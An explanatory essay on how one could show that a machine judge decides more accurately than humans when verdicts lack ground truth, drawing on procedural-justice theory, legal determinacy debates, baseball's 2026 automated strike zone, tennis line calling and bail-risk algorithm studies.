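# How to argue that a machine decides more accurately when its verdicts cannot be checked

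## What is a correct verdict when there is no answer to check it against?

A verdict is the answer that a decision procedure gives in one case, such as "guilty" from a jury, "strike" from a baseball umpire, or "five years" from a sentencing judge. It is easy to find out how often some procedures are right. If a forecaster predicts rain for Tuesday, anyone can check on Tuesday whether it rained. Such checks depend on ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. Courts mostly lack one, so when a jury acquits, they usually can't look up whether the defendant committed the crime. Referees of scientific papers and panels of experts often lack one too.

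The gap matters for the debate over "robot judges", or AI decision-makers. The legal scholar Michael Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, observes that lawyers usually treat them as a trade-off in which the public may lose some accuracy but gains speed and low cost, so they ask whether the machine is accurate enough. If someone could show that the machine is more accurate than the human judge, there would be no loss of accuracy to weigh, but this is difficult to show without the right answers.

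### Four ways for the answer to be missing

In the simplest case, a fact exists but nobody can observe it. Either the defendant fired the gun or he did not, and the court has only traces and testimony. Sometimes later evidence, such as a DNA test, reveals the fact, and Hasday suggests testing machines on the transcripts of trials where such evidence confirmed or contradicted the original finding. Those trials are an unusual sample, though, because they happened to leave testable evidence and somebody thought them worth reopening.

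Sometimes the verdict determines whether the fact needed to check it can be observed. A court can see whether a released defendant commits a new crime before trial, but not whether a jailed one would have. Similarly, a lender learns which borrowers default and learns nothing about the applicants it rejected. The records therefore show when a decision was too lenient, but not when it was too strict.

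A different problem arises when everyone agrees on the facts but disagrees about the standard, such as what the words of a statute require. More observation, even a film of the whole event, would not resolve that disagreement.

Finally, in some decisions the procedure makes the result right. When two captains toss a coin to decide who starts the game, nothing about the teams makes either result correct before the coin lands.

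### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). They differ in whether a right result exists apart from the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to reach it. In perfect procedural justice, both are true. Rawls's example is dividing a cake, where the person who cuts it takes the last slice and so has a reason to cut evenly. In imperfect procedural justice, a right result exists, but no workable procedure reaches it every time. Rawls's example is the criminal trial, which should end in conviction if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but can go wrong even when everybody follows the rules. The coin toss belongs to the third kind, pure procedural justice, in which no right result exists apart from the procedure. Similarly, the winner of a fair lottery deserves the prize only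 because the draw was fair. Mandle and Reidy (2014), in *Procedural justice*, say that the outcomes justify the procedure in the case of cakes and trials, whereas in a lottery the procedure justifies the outcome.

A verdict is accurate when it matches a right answer that exists independently of it, so it makes no sense to call one procedure more accurate than another where no such answer exists. Suppose a worn coin lands heads 52 times in 100, and an electronic randomiser gives heads 50 times in 100. The randomiser is fairer but not more accurate, because neither device ever gave a mistaken result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Justice* remarks of the coin toss, neither team had a claim of justice to go first. A camera might still read the fallen coin more accurately than a referee does, because which face came up is an ordinary fact. Questions of guilt and reoffending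 also have right answers, so one procedure can miss them less often than another. The same is true of a disputed statute only if the dispute has a right answer or the people comparing verdicts settle on a standard first.

In *Crime Stories* (2004), the Australian legal scholar John Morss disagreed with Rawls's classification and argued that the criminal trial is pure procedural justice. In his view, nobody can assess a trial's result from outside it, and the outcome is correct if the procedure was. If he is right, a machine could never convict more accurately than a jury.

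One of Morss's own examples counts against this position. Lindy Chamberlain spent more than three years in an Australian prison for murdering her baby daughter Azaria, whom she said a dingo had taken, before a court quashed the conviction in 1988. Morss allows journalists and the public to ask what really happened to the child, but he treats the trial's truth as something separate. Yet the authorities reopened the case after the baby's missing jacket turned up, and the jacket was evidence of what had happened to her, not of whether the jury had followed its instructions. Poama (2012), in *The Globalization of What?*, rejects a similar view about global criminal justice, partly because fair procedure alone cannot account for the logic of punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more usual account, on which trial procedures are justified mainly by punishing the guilty and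 acquitting the innocent. It adds that a procedure can also treat people well or badly whatever the result, a point Morss could welcome. For questions of guilt, Rawls's classification seems the better one.

The legal system treats the US Supreme Court's rulings as correct because no court can reverse them. As Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the Court in 1953, "we are infallible only because we are final". His remark makes sense only if "correct" also has a second sense, in which the justices can be wrong like anyone else.

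### Vehicles in the park

People have long disagreed about whether a dispute over a legal standard can have a right answer. A standard example comes from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), who imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

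Hasday uses the example to distinguish determinate from indeterminate cases. A case is determinate if all competent judges would give the same verdict after a full review of the evidence, and indeterminate if they would not. Driving an ordinary truck through the park for no special reason is a determinate case. The case of a child in a toy car is indeterminate on the law, because a strict reader of the text might fine the child and a judge who considers context would not. If witnesses differ over whether the truck entered the park, the case may be indeterminate on the facts. A case can also be indeterminate on both, as when judges disagree about whether the toy car had a motor and whether a motor matters.

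Determinacy means agreement among competent judges, which is different from truth. If a skilful forger plants the evidence, every competent judge may reach the same wrong finding. Judges may also never agree on whether the truck entered the park, although it either did or did not.

People can also misjudge how much agreement there is. In a 2023 Supreme Court case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them on a two-day trip to an amusement park, with a night in a hotel. Barrett argued that, as a matter of common sense, the instruction didn't cover the trip. In a survey that Hasday cites, only 8% of non-lawyers thought the babysitter had broken the rule.

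### Does the law have right answers?

The legal realists, mostly American scholars of the early twentieth century, doubted that rules settle cases. According to *Hart on Judicial Interpretation*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, they thought borderline cases showed that laws cannot be rules at all. Hart replied, as Schauer (2008) reconstructs his argument in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, that the realists had focused on difficult appeals at the edge of the law and overlooked how clear the law is in everyday cases.

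Karl Llewellyn, a leading legal realist, conceded that litigated cases are unusual, writing that they stand to the whole pool of disputes "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". This only partly helps the case for machine judges. The law has plenty of right answers, but most of them are in disputes that never reach court, because people seldom pay lawyers to contest a clear case.

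Hart held that judges use discretion in the penumbra and decide more or less as legislators do. Their rulings there can be wise or foolish but not accurate, because there is no earlier legal answer for them to match.

Lon Fuller of Harvard attacked Hart's idea that words have a core of plain meaning. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from clear that a rule against vehicles in the park excludes it. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) argues that interpreters should look for the aims of a whole provision, not the standard meaning of single words. There is still a right answer on this view, but it depends on those aims. According to a review in the journal Jotwell, Schauer agrees with Hart that a core of plain meaning exists, and credits Fuller with capturing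 an American sense that judges may depart from it on rare occasions.

Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher and Hart's best-known critic, went further and argued that even hard cases have right answers. In his view, the law contains principles as well as rules, and a judge who runs out of rules must still apply the principles. One of his main examples was a New York man who murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought the judges were finding the law rather than making it. If he is right, the answer to a hard legal question is like the fact of a defendant's guilt, which exists even though nobody can look it up. The American judge Richard Posner, whom Morss quotes with approval, doubted that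 difficult legal questions have right answers in any sense Plato would have recognised.

An advocate of machine judges doesn't need to settle this disagreement, but does need to say which cases the claim of greater accuracy covers. It can cover every case on Dworkin's view, and core cases and disputes of fact on Hart's. Only someone who thinks every legal question is indeterminate must reject the claim for all questions of law, and Hasday finds that position hard to defend when some cases are as clear as the truck. Anyone who holds that position also can't claim that human judges get the law right more often than machines.

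A less demanding notion of accuracy avoids the philosophy. Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor whom Hasday quotes, suggests that an uncommon answer is less accurate in the sense that most judges would have answered differently. Accuracy in this sense could be measured, but the definition has a serious drawback. A majority of judges could never be mistaken, and a machine that copied the majority would be right by definition.

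### More accurate, without knowing how accurate

The claim that a machine decides more accurately is comparative. We can tell which of two sets of verdicts is more accurate without knowing how accurate either is, much as we can use a balance to tell which of two stones is heavier without knowing what either weighs.

Suppose a judge chooses between two possible verdicts and is right with an unknown probability *p*. A second judge copies the first in a randomly chosen 90% of cases and tosses a fair coin in the rest, and so is right with probability 0.9*p* + 0.05. The first judge is more accurate by 0.1*p* − 0.05, or 0.1 × (*p* − 0.5), which is positive whenever *p* exceeds one half. If *p* is 0.6, the two judges are right 60% and 59% of the time. If *p* is 0.9, the figures are 90% and 86%. We can therefore conclude that the first judge is more accurate without an answer key, provided we assume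 that this judge is right more than half the time. If the first judge is wrong more often than right, the second is more accurate.

A comparison also needs a common standard, or at least a result that holds under each rival standard, because the choice of standard can change which decider is more accurate. Suppose there are 100 park cases, of which 80 are clear and 20 are cases where the text of the rule favours one verdict and its purpose the other. A human judge follows the purpose when they conflict, but gets 10 of the clear cases wrong through overwork. A machine follows the text and makes no mistakes in the clear cases. If the text is the right standard, the machine gets 100 cases right and the judge 70. If the purpose is the right standard, the machine gets 80 right and the judge 90.

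Now suppose the machine is programmed to follow the rule's purpose, as the judge does, and still makes no errors. It scores 80 to the judge's 70 under the textual standard and 100 to the judge's 90 under the purposive one. We can then call the machine more accurate without deciding how to read the rule.

None of this shows that the more accurate procedure is good enough. Few people would want their own trial decided by a procedure that is right 55% of the time, even if the alternative is right only 52% of the time.

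### Hasday's three routes

Hasday describes three ways to support a comparative claim. One is consensus, which is available when everyone with a stake in the verdicts accepts that the machine is more accurate. His example is the robot umpire, which calls balls and strikes in professional baseball. He finds no counterpart in the courts and thinks one unlikely, because litigation produces so many indeterminate cases. Consensus removes the practical need for proof, although everyone might be mistaken.

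Where people disagree, an advocate can compare the measured results of human and machine decisions. In Hasday's account, both sides must first agree on the aim of a legal proceeding and accept a measurable stand-in for it. The advocate then uses data to show that the machine does better on that measure. Supporters of algorithms for bail decisions argue this way, but in much of the law the first two steps can't be completed. Criminal sentencing has no single agreed aim, because judges may pursue retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation all at once. Contract law arguably has one, which is to find out what the parties intended, but Hasday can conceive of no measure for it. He proposes scoring both human and machine judges by how often the judges above them agree with their decisions.

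An advocate who takes the process route uses no score, and instead argues that the way the machine reaches its verdicts makes them more likely to be right, even though nobody can check them. Hasday mainly proposes a machine that predicts how each qualified human judge would rule and then issues the majority's verdict. He defends it with the Condorcet jury theorem, a mathematical result about majority votes. The case against the coin-tossing judge was also an argument from process, and we had to assume that the first judge is right more often than not. Hasday has to assume something similar about real judges, which he thinks is reasonable because governments choose them for their legal expertise.

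## Why is the robot umpire accepted as more accurate than the human one?

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, an umpire crouching behind home plate must call it a strike or a ball. It is a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above the plate, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out and four balls let him walk to first base, so a single call can decide a game. A professional fastball reaches the plate in about 450 milliseconds and spends about 10 of them above it, according to figures Hasday quotes.

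Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced its Automated Ball-Strike System in March 2026. According to Sports Illustrated, twelve Hawk-Eye cameras track each pitch, and a computer compares the ball's position with a zone fitted to the batter. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026) defines that zone as an upright rectangle at the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. MLB says the system is accurate to about one-sixth of an inch.

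The human umpire still makes the first call on every pitch. The batter, pitcher or catcher then has two seconds to challenge it by tapping his helmet or cap, with no help from the dugout. The scoreboard shows the path of the ball, and the machine's verdict replaces the umpire's if they differ. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails (Newsday, 2026).

### What the 2026 figures measure

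Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, and the machine overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%. The Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49%, and pitchers, who seldom challenged, 40%.

The success rate of challenges overstates how often umpires are wrong, because players challenged only about four of the roughly 150 ball-strike calls in a game and chose the ones they thought were wrong. Two weeks into the season, 54% of challenges were succeeding, yet MLB put the umpires' accuracy over all calls at 93.5%, according to Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026).

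The overturn rate can also change while the umpiring stays the same. Suppose an umpire gets 11 of 150 calls wrong. If players challenge four calls and win two, the overturn rate is 50%. If bolder players challenge eight of the same 150 calls and win three, the rate is 37.5%.

Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), which covers games up to June, shows that teams with both challenges in hand won 60% of those they made in the first inning but only 44% in the eighth. Players probably made more doubtful challenges late in the game because an unused challenge is worthless once the game ends. That is more likely than umpires seeing much better by the eighth inning. Catchers' higher success rate probably reflects a better view of the plate and better judgement about when to challenge, so it is weak evidence about the umpires' accuracy.

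### Hasday's condition for consensus

People believed the machine was more accurate before the 2026 results. Hasday, writing before the major leagues adopted it, found that even opponents of robot umpires conceded this. He explains the agreement by sorting pitches into the same four categories as legal cases. A belt-high pitch down the middle is determinate. Other pitches are indeterminate because umpires disagree about the size of the zone, because the ball passes too close to the edge to tell from the cameras where it went, or for both reasons.

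Out of every hundred pitches or cases, let *A* be the number that are determinate and *B* the number that are not. Let *C* be the human error rate on the determinate ones and *D* the machine's. Hasday says a consensus can form that the machine is more accurate if

*A* × (*C* − *D*) > *B*.

In his example, the human errs on 8% of the 95 determinate pitches and the machine errs on none. The human therefore makes 95 × 8% = 7.6 mistakes that the machine avoids. Since 7.6 is more than 5, the machine makes fewer mistakes overall, whatever anyone believes about the other five pitches.

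If only 40 in 100 of a court's cases are determinate and the error rates stay the same, the machine avoids 40 × 8% = 3.2 mistakes. This is far less than 60, so the condition fails.

The condition is so demanding because it counts the machine as wrong, and the human as right, in every indeterminate case. The machine then makes *A* × *D* + *B* mistakes and the human makes *A* × *C*, and comparing the two totals gives Hasday's inequality. He concedes in a footnote that the assumption is "undoubtedly an overstatement". Suppose instead that the human judge is only 5 percentage points more accurate than the machine on indeterminate cases. Over the 60 indeterminate cases in the same court, the human gets 60 × 5% = 3.0 more verdicts right, but the machine gets 3.2 more right on the determinate cases, so it is slightly more accurate overall.

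A machine judge that fails Hasday's test may therefore still be more accurate than a human judge, but the determinate cases alone can't establish that. Someone must also argue that the human advantage on the remaining cases is below about 5.3 points, which nobody can measure directly because those cases have no agreed answer.

### Does baseball itself pass?

Hasday's 8% is roughly the umpires' error rate on all pitches, but his example applies it only to determinate pitches. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* lets us separate the two rates. In 2025 umpires got 92.83% of calls right overall. They were right on 99.73% of pitches well away from the edge of the zone, but on only 82.2% of those within about one ball's width of it, which made up 39.5% of the total. So about 7.0 of the 7.2 mistakes in every hundred calls came near the edge.

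Most of those close pitches are still determinate for a camera. The band around the edge is nearly six inches across, and MLB officials have said that 95% of the machine's readings are correct to within 0.39 inches. If pitches fall evenly across the band, about five in every hundred calls are too close for the cameras to settle, which matches Hasday's guess. Umpires can hardly do better than chance on these calls, so these calls would account for two or three of the 7.2 mistakes. That leaves fewer than five mistakes on the determinate pitches, so baseball narrowly fails the worst-case test.

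This rough estimate suggests that the inequality is not really why people accept the machine. They accept it because hardly anyone thinks an umpire can judge the closest pitches more accurately than twelve cameras. Even Defector (2026), an essay with reservations about always deferring to the machine, concedes that a human would be no more accurate within that sixth of an inch. Few lawyers would concede that human judges are no more accurate than a machine in hard cases.

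### Why courts get the hard cases

An umpire must call every pitch that the batter lets go by, but legal disputes with a clear answer seldom reach a judge. Economists call this a selection effect, and it arises largely because the parties have incentives to settle.

Suppose two companies dispute a debt of $100,000 and a trial would cost each of them $20,000. If both think the creditor has a 95% chance of winning, the creditor expects to gain $75,000 from a trial after costs, and the debtor expects to lose $115,000. Any settlement between those sums is better for both. Now suppose the law is unclear, and the creditor puts its chances at 75% while the debtor puts them at 30%. The creditor expects $55,000 from a trial and the debtor expects to lose only $50,000, so no settlement satisfies both and they go to court.

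A difference in settlement rates can greatly change the mix of cases that reach a judge. Suppose 950 of 1,000 disputes are determinate, the same proportion as in Hasday's baseball example. If 2% of the determinate disputes and 60% of the indeterminate ones reach a judge, the court hears 19 determinate cases and 30 indeterminate ones. About 61% of its cases are then indeterminate, compared with 5% of the original disputes.

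Hasday thinks asylum claims, foreclosures and patent applications may be closer to baseball, because lawyers don't pick and choose those cases. The human error rate could be substantial there too. He cites a survey in which many federal judges admitted that their caseloads left them too little time to reflect on their work or read the relevant precedents. He still expects more disagreement than in baseball, because judges differ over legal philosophy more than umpires differ over the strike zone, and most of the facts in a lawsuit come from memory instead of video.

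### A strike zone redrawn for the machine

Baseball's standard was also disputed, and MLB responded by changing it. The 2026 rule book still defines the strike zone as a solid region above the plate, with limits that depend on the batter's stance, and counts a pitch as a strike if any part of the ball passes through any part of that region. The machine does not use the stance and checks the ball at one flat plane. Human umpires tended to call an oval zone that matched neither definition.

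The league adjusted the machine's zone several times during minor-league trials. It narrowed the zone from 19 inches to 17, and raised the top from 51% of the batter's height to 53.5% after pitchers complained. Hasday reports that the league also replaced a three-dimensional zone with a flat one, against the written rule, because players and fans didn't think a pitch that clipped the back of the three-dimensional zone was a strike.

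A pitch can now be a strike under the rule book but a ball according to the machine. In March 2026 an umpire called Giancarlo Stanton out on a sinking pitch, but the call was overturned because the machine measured the pitch as missing its zone by less than a tenth of an inch. BroBible (2026) points out that the pitch had very probably passed through the written zone at the front of the plate, which would make the umpire's call correct under the rule book.

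Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), published by an independent group that grades umpires, calls the new system "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". The group adopted the machine's zone for its own grades and stopped giving umpires a margin of error. It expected these changes to lower umpires' measured accuracy by about two percentage points, even if they saw pitches as well as before.

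Using the machine to grade umpires is partly circular, but the machine's advantage is real. MLB could have programmed the solid zone, the flat one or the umpires' oval, and cameras would probably apply any of them more closely than a person can. Cameras are better at measuring where the ball went, but that doesn't determine where the edge of the zone should be. The league consulted players and fans and then chose a zone, which it could do because one body runs the sport. No court system can settle every disputed standard in advance this way.

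### Objections that grant the machine's accuracy

Critics of machine judges often complain that nobody can see how the machines reach a decision, or that they will repeat the biases of past judges. Hasday thinks these are mostly worries about accuracy. He uses baseball to test this, since people there still object to a machine whose accuracy they accept. He finds four such objections and rejects them all.

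The machine may be too accurate, calling strikes that are technically correct but that no player expects. Pitches at the corners of the zone are very hard to hit, and human umpires often call them balls. Hasday replies that programmers can build in the expected exceptions, and the switch to a flat zone supports this. He adds that if people want corner pitches to be strikes only some of the time, the machine could call them strikes at random 60% of the time.

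Random calls reduce accuracy if each pitch has a right answer. Suppose 60 of every 100 corner pitches really are strikes but nobody can tell which. A machine that always calls a strike gets 60 right. One that calls strikes at random 60% of the time gets 36 of the strikes and 16 of the balls right, or 52 in all. If there is no right answer, randomising doesn't reduce accuracy, but the machine can't be more accurate than the umpire on those pitches either. Hasday's suggestion may improve the game, but it doesn't support the claim that the machine is more accurate.

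Some people think certain umpire biases are good because they reward skill or keep the game interesting. Umpires give star pitchers the benefit of the doubt. In one analysis that Hasday cites, a pitcher with five All-Star appearances had a 14.9% chance of getting a strike call on a true ball, about a sixth higher than an ordinary pitcher's chance. Umpires also favour whichever side is behind in the count, calling more strikes when the batter has three balls and fewer when he has two strikes. Similarly, a judge may trust a lawyer with a long record of honesty. Hasday answers that people could program any bias they wanted into a machine, but that no league or court would openly agree to do so, and that people disagree about which biases are good.

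His answer works well for baseball. A pitcher's reputation might help an umpire guess where a blurred pitch went, but the cameras make the guess unnecessary. A court has no camera to show whether a lawyer's assertion is true. If lawyers with a reputation for honesty make fewer false assertions, that reputation is evidence, and a machine that ignored it could be less accurate, so the objection does concern accuracy.

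Catchers practise "framing", catching the ball with small movements that make a near miss look like a strike. By one estimate, an expert framer saves his team as many as 25 runs a season, enough for two or three wins. A machine that called every pitch would make this skill useless, and Hasday expects machine judges to do the same to lawyers' skill at leading judges to the wrong result. He sees no reason to preserve skills that cause mistakes.

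Catchers' skill has kept much of its value so far, because umpires still make the first call and players challenge only about 3% of calls. Some catchers have also become valuable for their challenges, such as J. T. Realmuto of Philadelphia, who won 81% of his. Hasday's reply about lawyers covers only the misleading part of their work. Lawyers also find evidence and arguments that a judge would have missed, and a legal system that stopped rewarding them for this could become less accurate.

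Hasday considers the strongest objection to be that a single decision maker, MLB, would set the zone for every game, although he had to piece this objection together from hints in other people's criticisms. Human umpires can quietly widen the zone in a lopsided game, which everyone may welcome but no league would announce as a rule. If MLB programs the zone badly, it spoils every game, not just those called by one umpire with poor judgement.

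Umpires already answer to a central authority, which weakens the contrast. FanGraphs reports that when MLB tightened its standards for grading umpires in 2025, pitchers and catchers noticed early in the season that the strike zone seemed smaller. A league can also correct a program for every ballpark at once.

Hasday replies that the objection justifies only leaving indeterminate pitches to humans, and that the challenge system does roughly this. Since a failed challenge hurts the team, players should contest only clear mistakes. The first season only partly supports this, since 46% of challenges failed. Passan (2026), in *MLB 2026*, counted 175 challenges in the first 47 games, of which 42 were decided by less than half an inch. A dozen fell within the machine's stated margin of error, and the machine ruled on those too. Cricket handles such cases better, because the umpire's original decision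 stands when ball-tracking shows a marginal result.

Hasday imagines a similar arrangement for courts, in which a losing party could appeal to a machine but would pay the other side's legal fees if the appeal failed. The penalty would have to be enormous to keep out doubtful cases. If a litigant stands to gain $100,000 and risks $20,000 in fees, an appeal is profitable on average whenever its chance of success is better than one in six. Deterring everyone with less than a 90% chance would take a penalty of $900,000, which would also scare off many people with excellent cases.

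People accept that the machine is more accurate, but most do not want it to make every call. Michigan Public (2025) reports that players and fans preferred the challenge system to full automation in the league's trials. In a 2024 league poll, only 11% of team personnel and 23% of fans wanted the machine to call every pitch.

### The mark on the clay

Tennis has gone further towards full automation, and cameras make the line calls at most large tournaments. On grass and hard courts the ball usually leaves no clear mark, so players have little evidence to dispute a call. On clay it leaves a visible mark, which umpires inspected for decades. The men's tour extended electronic calling to its clay events in 2025 and told umpires to stop checking the marks.

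A dispute soon followed at the Madrid Open that April. The system ruled that a shot by Alejandro Davidovich Fokina was in, but his opponent, Alexander Zverev, thought the mark showed that it was out. When the umpire declined to inspect the mark, Zverev photographed it with his phone and received a warning for unsportsmanlike conduct. The French Open, the most important clay tournament, kept its human line judges in 2025 and announced that it would keep them in 2026.

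The mark a ball leaves on clay is an imperfect record of where it landed. The ball flattens and skids as it lands, and loose or uneven clay can blur the outline or leave part of the contact invisible. The cameras can also be wrong, because their verdict depends on careful calibration and on the software's estimate of where the ball touched the ground. Calling the mark misleading because it disagrees with the cameras would assume that the cameras are more accurate, which is the claim in dispute. A fair test would need an independent measurement, such as high-speed film of the bounce taken at ground level.

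A pitch leaves no mark, and most people learn where it went from the machine's own graphic. Passan thinks the system convinces fans because its calls don't look wrong. Litigants are more like tennis players on clay, who can check a call against the mark the ball left. They often saw the events or hold documents about them, and a defendant usually knows whether he committed the crime, so they will weigh a machine's verdict against evidence they already trust.

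## Can a substitute measure stand in for the missing answers?

When people won't take a machine's accuracy on trust, its advocates can try to demonstrate it with data. Hasday's argument from comparison requires an agreed aim, an agreed measure of that aim, and evidence that the machine scores better on that measure. Bail hearings are the standard example because their purpose is unusually narrow.

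Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In most states the judge should consider only whether the defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. Supporters of algorithms therefore describe the aim as limiting flight and danger while jailing as few people as possible. Their substitute measure counts how many defendants miss a court date or are arrested again before trial. The judge and the machine must be compared at the same release rate, because otherwise a judge who jailed everybody would get a perfect score.

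### Bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared New York City's judges with an algorithm. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by between 14.4% and 24.7% while jailing people at the same rate as the judges, or jail between 18.5% and 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures means failing to appear in court, because New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight, as the working-paper version explains (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017).

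The data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The algorithm estimates the risk of missing a court date from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, using a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. The researchers built it on one part of the data and tested it on another, so it couldn't score well by memorising cases. Judges had released almost half of the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

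Jailed defendants can't miss court, so nobody knows how many would have if released. But when the algorithm would jail someone whom a judge released, the records show what that person did while free, and so what jail would have prevented. The researchers therefore began by letting the algorithm only add people to those the judges had jailed, which they could test without guesswork. They also needed judges of differing strictness who heard similar cases. New York had such judges, because which judge hears a case there depends mainly on who is working that day.

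In a hypothetical example, two judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge jails 10 defendants, and 18 of the other 90 miss court. The strict judge jails 20, and 15 of the other 80 miss court. The algorithm then chooses ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. If six of the ten are among the 18 who missed court, the lenient judge and the algorithm have together jailed 20 people, as many as the strict judge, but 12 of the people they released missed court instead of 15.

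In the real data, the stricter judges' jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of the most lenient fifth of judges, and crime among their defendants was 18.7% lower. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by raising the jailing rate only 6.3 points, or a 32.9% reduction by raising it the full 13.

In the headline estimates, the algorithm also frees people whom judges jailed, so these estimates need a further assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That would be too optimistic if judges had jailed them for a good reason missing from the records, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

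Suppose the algorithm jails 100 people whom judges released, half of whom missed court, and frees 100 whom judges jailed. If the people it frees miss court 10% of the time, as released defendants with similar records do, the swap prevents 50 missed dates and adds 10, for a net gain of 40. If they are three times as likely to miss court as their records suggest, the gain falls to 20, and at five times it disappears. The researchers published their estimates as ranges because they tried different assumptions of this kind, and they found gains even under some fairly extreme ones.

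They also tested whether judges' unrecorded impressions were useful. They trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions from the records, then released defendants in order of how likely judges were to release them. This algorithm had no data on a defendant's manner or appearance, yet it outperformed the real judges by a wide margin. What judges saw in the courtroom seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

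The results were similar outside New York. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, an algorithm could have reduced crime (which here included re-arrest) by 18.8% or jailed 24.5% fewer people.

### Objections to the aim and the measure

Some critics reject the first step because they think bail hearings should also reduce racial disparities. Hasday cites the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey, which accepted that the state's algorithm had drastically cut the jail population without reducing public safety. The group still criticised the algorithm for failing to address racial bias in who stays in jail.

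Kleinberg and colleagues reply that a suitably designed release rule could reduce crime, jailing and racial disparities at the same time. If so, we could prefer that rule without agreeing on how much each aim matters, just as we could prefer the machine that did better under both readings of the rule in the park example. Human judges don't set a high standard on racial disparities either. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang report in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* that black defendants in their data were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to have to post money bail.

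This reply works only for aims that somebody has measured. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves point out that sentencing has several competing aims, so an algorithm that predicts reoffending better than a judge does would not necessarily choose better sentences.

Other critics accept the aim but object to the measure. The Bail Project, an American non-profit, points out that people miss court because of a medical emergency, a sick child or simple forgetfulness, none of which is flight. It would rather measure how likely someone is to deliberately evade prosecution, but no available data show this.

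Re-arrest has a more serious flaw as a measure of danger, because it depends on the police as well as on the defendant. Suppose judges release 1,000 people in each of two districts, and 100 in each commit a crime. The police patrol one district heavily and arrest 60 of its offenders, but arrest only 30 in the other. An algorithm that predicts arrests will rate people from the first district as twice as risky. A judge who correctly rates the two districts as equally dangerous will appear less accurate than the algorithm when both are tested against re-arrest.

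When an algorithm predicts a substitute measure, giving it more data can make it less accurate about what the measure stands for. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives an example in which telling a risk algorithm where people live improves its predictions of arrest but makes its estimates of how dangerous they are less accurate. The example contradicts a widely shared view, described in the paper, that researchers should give a risk algorithm all the data they have because useless information will do no harm.

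Kleinberg and colleagues have a partial answer, since their algorithm's advantage held for every category of crime. When they trained it on violent crimes, it could have cut murder, rape and robbery by 57.3% without jailing more people. Police probably have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for murder than for a minor drug offence, so this figure should depend less on where they patrol, though it is still based on arrests.

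### Do the algorithms really predict better?

The third step is also in dispute. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes how the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed short descriptions of real defendants to 400 people recruited online and asked them who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. That is a poor result for COMPAS, but the participants were not judges, and they saw only a tidy summary of each case, without the distractions of a courtroom.

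Most of the tools that courts use are also simpler than the New York algorithm. They are old-fashioned statistical checklists, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of the evidence (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). Researchers often grade such tools by the chance that a person who goes on to offend has a higher score than one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In one survey of six pretrial tools, the grades ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The tools therefore rank people better than guessing would, but these grades don't show whether they do better than judges.

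*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) addressed that question with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial studied the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on nine factors covering their age and criminal history. The judge, who received its recommendation only in randomly chosen cases, either required cash bail or released the defendant without a deposit. The researchers counted it as a mistake to release someone who then misbehaved or to impose cash bail on someone who would have behaved without it.

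Unnecessary bail can't be observed in any single case, but the random split lets us compare the totals. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with the recommendation and 1,000 without, and the same unknown number of people in each group would behave if released. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 560 people who behave and 140 who don't. With it, the judge releases 580 who behave and 140 who don't. Then 20 fewer people faced unnecessary bail in the group with the recommendation, whatever the unknown number is.

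In the trial, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The researchers also estimated how accurate the tool would have been alone, though they could only narrow this to a range from the trial data. They concluded that it would have been less accurate than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed unnecessary bail more often. Replacing the judge with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also gave worse results.

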